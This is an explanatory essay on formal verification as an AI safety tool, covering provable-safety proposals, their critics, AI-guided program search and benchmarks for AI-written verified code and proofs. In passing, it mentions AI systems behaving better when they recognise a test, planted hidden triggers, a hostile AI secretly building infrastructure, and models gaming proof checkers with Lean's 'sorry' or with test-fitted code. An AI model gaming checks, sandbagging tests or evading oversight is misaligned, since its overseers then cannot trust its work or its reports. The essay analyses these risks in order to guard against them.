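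The biggest obstacle is that nobody knows a short rule for most of what a frontier system does, and there may not be one. Tegmark responds that the vast majority of a large language model's parameters store facts instead of algorithms. If researchers could move the facts into a database, the remaining algorithm might be small enough to verify. This would help with a question like "What is the capital of Peru?", though a proof about the algorithm wouldn't show that the database is correct. It is less clear how this would help with recognizing sarcasm, which is neither a stored fact nor, as far as anyone knows, a short algorithm.

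A faithful extraction would also reproduce the network's mistakes. Language models often add numbers by combining approximate signals, so code extracted from one might add incorrectly. The proof in step 4 would then fail, which would be useful to know, but someone would still have to write a better program.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that there is no alternative to proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, the property can be violated, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find out how. For a precisely described system, they are right that the absence of any proof means a violation is possible. But the shortest proof may be too long for any computer to find or store, so failing to find one doesn't show that the system is unsafe. Verifying even small ReLU networks can take exponential time.

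### Guarantees about the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader research program that includes Tegmark and Omohundro's plan. A system that is "guaranteed safe" in the paper's sense needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a promise that harm is impossible.

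For an insulin pump, the world model might describe how food, exercise and insulin change a patient's blood sugar. The specification might require the chance of a dangerous low to stay below one in a million per day. The verifier would have to prove that this limit holds for all the patients and meals that the world model covers. If the model leaves out the effect of a fever, a feverish patient could still be in danger even if the proof is valid.

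Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't justify enough confidence in highly capable systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. A system might recognize a test and behave better during it, or someone might have planted a hidden trigger that is practically impossible to find. The researchers compare AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s, before better engineering theory brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

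The comparison supports using theory as well as tests, but bridge engineers estimate loads and add safety margins rather than prove that a bridge will stand. The main objection in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (Dickson, 2024) is similar. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as those symbols describe it accurately.

Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that the software was free of certain internal faults, not that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

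Dickson expects the gap to be much larger for the AI risks that people worry about most. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, one would have to predict what it does in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation of the body would also need accurate starting data. A map of one millionth of a human brain, made by researchers at Google, took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain would take up about a million times as much.

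Some kinds of harm are hard even to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone posts it with the wrong date, so a specification of misinformation would have to cover the context and what readers already believe. A chatbot's users also can't confirm that a proof they receive describes the system that answers them. Tegmark and Omohundro propose chips that detect tampering and erase their own cryptographic keys, but they say it is an open problem to prove that such detection works.

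Defenders of formal verification reply that Dickson attacks the most ambitious version of it. One reader of the essay pointed out that building a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. This is a good reply for known dangers, since comparing a sequence with a list is an ordinary programming task. But it doesn't address new pathogens, which are a large part of the worry about AI-assisted biology.

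Omohundro also replied in the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. He agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but wrote that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones so that proofs are possible. He mainly wants to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI, for instance by proving that a device can't leak its cryptographic keys.

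Another commenter accepted that one might prove that a program resists attack, but not that one could prove it harmless to everything else. A program might send a database on the internet a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown fault. A proof that ruled this out would have to describe every system the program might contact, including any undiscovered faults in it. Omohundro's narrower aim mostly avoids this problem, but gives up the guarantee that an AI system will do no harm. When someone suggested that a hostile AI could secretly build its own infrastructure, Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem.

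The two sides also disagreed about how much AI would help. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD in theorem proving by 2026, and thought this would make many safety applications possible. Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proofs but saw little evidence that it would soon help with modeling the world or specifying harm. The forecast about theorem proving came true. There is much less sign of progress on Dickson's two problems, which would remain even if proofs took no effort.

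### Letting the model write the rule

A language model that adds unreliably when it answers directly can still write a one-line program that adds perfectly. This suggests checking the programs a model writes instead of trying to explain the network. If a program passes, people run it instead of the network for that task.

This works best when checking a solution is much easier than finding one. A proof in a formal language is a string of symbols in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for the proof language MetaMath that is only 300 lines long and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Finding a proof is harder because the possibilities multiply. If a 40-step proof offers two choices at each step, there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, sequences to try. Splitting it into two separate 20-step proofs leaves only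 2 × 2²⁰, or about 2.1 million. Language models help because they are good at suggesting promising steps and ways to divide the problem, and a sound checker will reject any invalid proof that results from a wrong suggestion.

Some search methods use the same division of labor without formal proofs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) introduced one called FunSearch. A language model proposes changes to a short program, a computer runs each version and scores the result, and the best versions go back to the model as examples.

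One of FunSearch's tasks was the cap set problem. In one version, each point has eight coordinates that can be 0, 1 or 2, which gives 6,561 points. The aim is to choose as many as possible without any three lying on a line, where lines wrap around from 2 to 0. The largest previously known set had 496 points, and FunSearch wrote a program that constructs one with 512. There are roughly 10⁷⁷⁹ ways to choose 512 of the points, too many to search. But for any two points, only one other point completes a line, so a computer can check the solution without anyone knowing how the language model came up with the program. It goes through the 130,816 pairs in the set and confirms that the third point is never in the set.

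Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies the idea to longer programs. Novikov and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. Anyone can confirm the result by working through the algebra.

AlphaEvolve also wrote a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity that would otherwise go unused. Novikov and colleagues write that the formula performed better than a neural network trained for the same task and was easier to understand, debug and deploy. In this case, an explicit rule written by an AI system replaced a learned model. However, the evidence for the formula comes from simulations and use, so it doesn't guarantee good performance on every future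 workload.

### Verified code in 2025 and 2026

A proof can cover every input. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean having a language model write both a program and a proof that the program meets a formal specification. One of the benchmark's tasks is to add two binary numbers. The specification requires the output to contain only zeros and ones, and its value to equal the sum of the two inputs' values. MIPS solved the same task by taking a trained network apart, but vericoding doesn't require anyone to train or examine a network for addition.

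The language model writes the code and the proof, and a checker accepts them or returns error messages. On most tasks, each model had five attempts. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for verifying programs in the language Rust) and 27% in Lean, which is popular among mathematicians. Each had a different set of tasks, so the gaps don't reflect only how hard each language is. In a related Dafny test, where models had to supply only the proof for existing code, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

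A 27% success rate would be far too low for unchecked code, but with a checker, the user usually gets no program instead of a wrong one and can try again with a better model.

Writing the code, the specification and the proof is harder. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) quotes results for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 189 tasks in Lean. The model wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and a correct specification for 52.3%, but a complete proof for only 4.9%.

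Verifying code in existing programming languages is also difficult. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested three models on 303 functions in C, a language in which programs manage memory directly. The models had to add the annotations that the verification tool VeriFast needs for a proof. Only 31.4% of the results passed. The rate was 24.6% when the models started from an ordinary-language description and 39.9% when they received the most complete formal description.

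By August 2026, researchers were testing whether agents could build whole collections of verified code. *Vero* (2026) evaluates agents based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and counts a task as solved only if the agent proves every specification. An agent can raise its partial score by proving the easy parts, and a missing proof may hide a fault in the code. The standard is demanding, because an agent with a 95% chance of proving each of 20 independent specifications would prove all 20 only 36% of the time.

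### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

The most impressive computer-checked proofs of 2026 are in mathematics. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic published the proof in September.

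In October, the company Axiom Math (2026) announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents took 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

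Mathematicians had already proved both theorems, so the agents had arguments to follow. But these projects show that AI can now write formal proofs far too long for a person to check by hand, and that people can rely on those proofs without trusting the agents.

Readers still have to understand what the proof checker has accepted. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, but the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check. Under it, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, and a reader must check the definitions of all of these to know that the formal theorem has the intended meaning. If one definition were wrong, a valid proof could establish a different theorem.

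Software specifications often resemble the second case, and they change whenever users want something new. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that strong results in formal mathematics may not carry over to verified code, which has far fewer benchmarks.

### When the specification is too weak

Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The specification must also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

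Bursuc and colleagues found this kind of problem in their own benchmark. They used language models to translate specifications between programming languages, and had to watch for translations that replaced a demanding condition with one that is always true. Manual checks of a sample still found a few specifications with trivial solutions. Some of the faults came from translation, and others from the people who wrote the originals. A second model can judge whether a specification matches a description in ordinary language, but it can't prove that it does.

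This approach can already replace a learned model with something much more reliable for tasks with a precise specification, such as arithmetic, sorting, file formats, cryptography and access rules. It can't decide whether a treatment suits a patient or whether an essay is persuasive, because nobody can state exactly what makes an answer right. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. One reason is that developers offering only verified tools would struggle to compete with those offering generally capable AI.

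A verified program can still limit what a general system does. Omohundro suggests that trusted systems check the actions an untrusted AI proposes. If an AI agent handles a company's payments, for example, a small program could block any payment above $1,000 or to an account that isn't on an approved list. The program's proof would hold whichever model the company used. But the program wouldn't stop the agent from persuading an employee to approve a fraudulent account. It also wouldn't stop the agent from making many payments of $999 to an approved account, unless the specification limited the total.

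The proof also covers only the finished program, not the conduct of the system that wrote it. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen the models' answers for attempts to get around the checker. In Lean, for instance, the word "sorry" lets an author leave a proof unfinished, so a file containing it can compile without proving anything. They also hid some tests from the models, which could otherwise have written code just to pass them. Screening the text catches such tricks, but an agent with access to files and tools can do harm outside its answer, such as copying private data while it writes a correct sorting program. To prevent that, developers have to restrict and monitor the agent.
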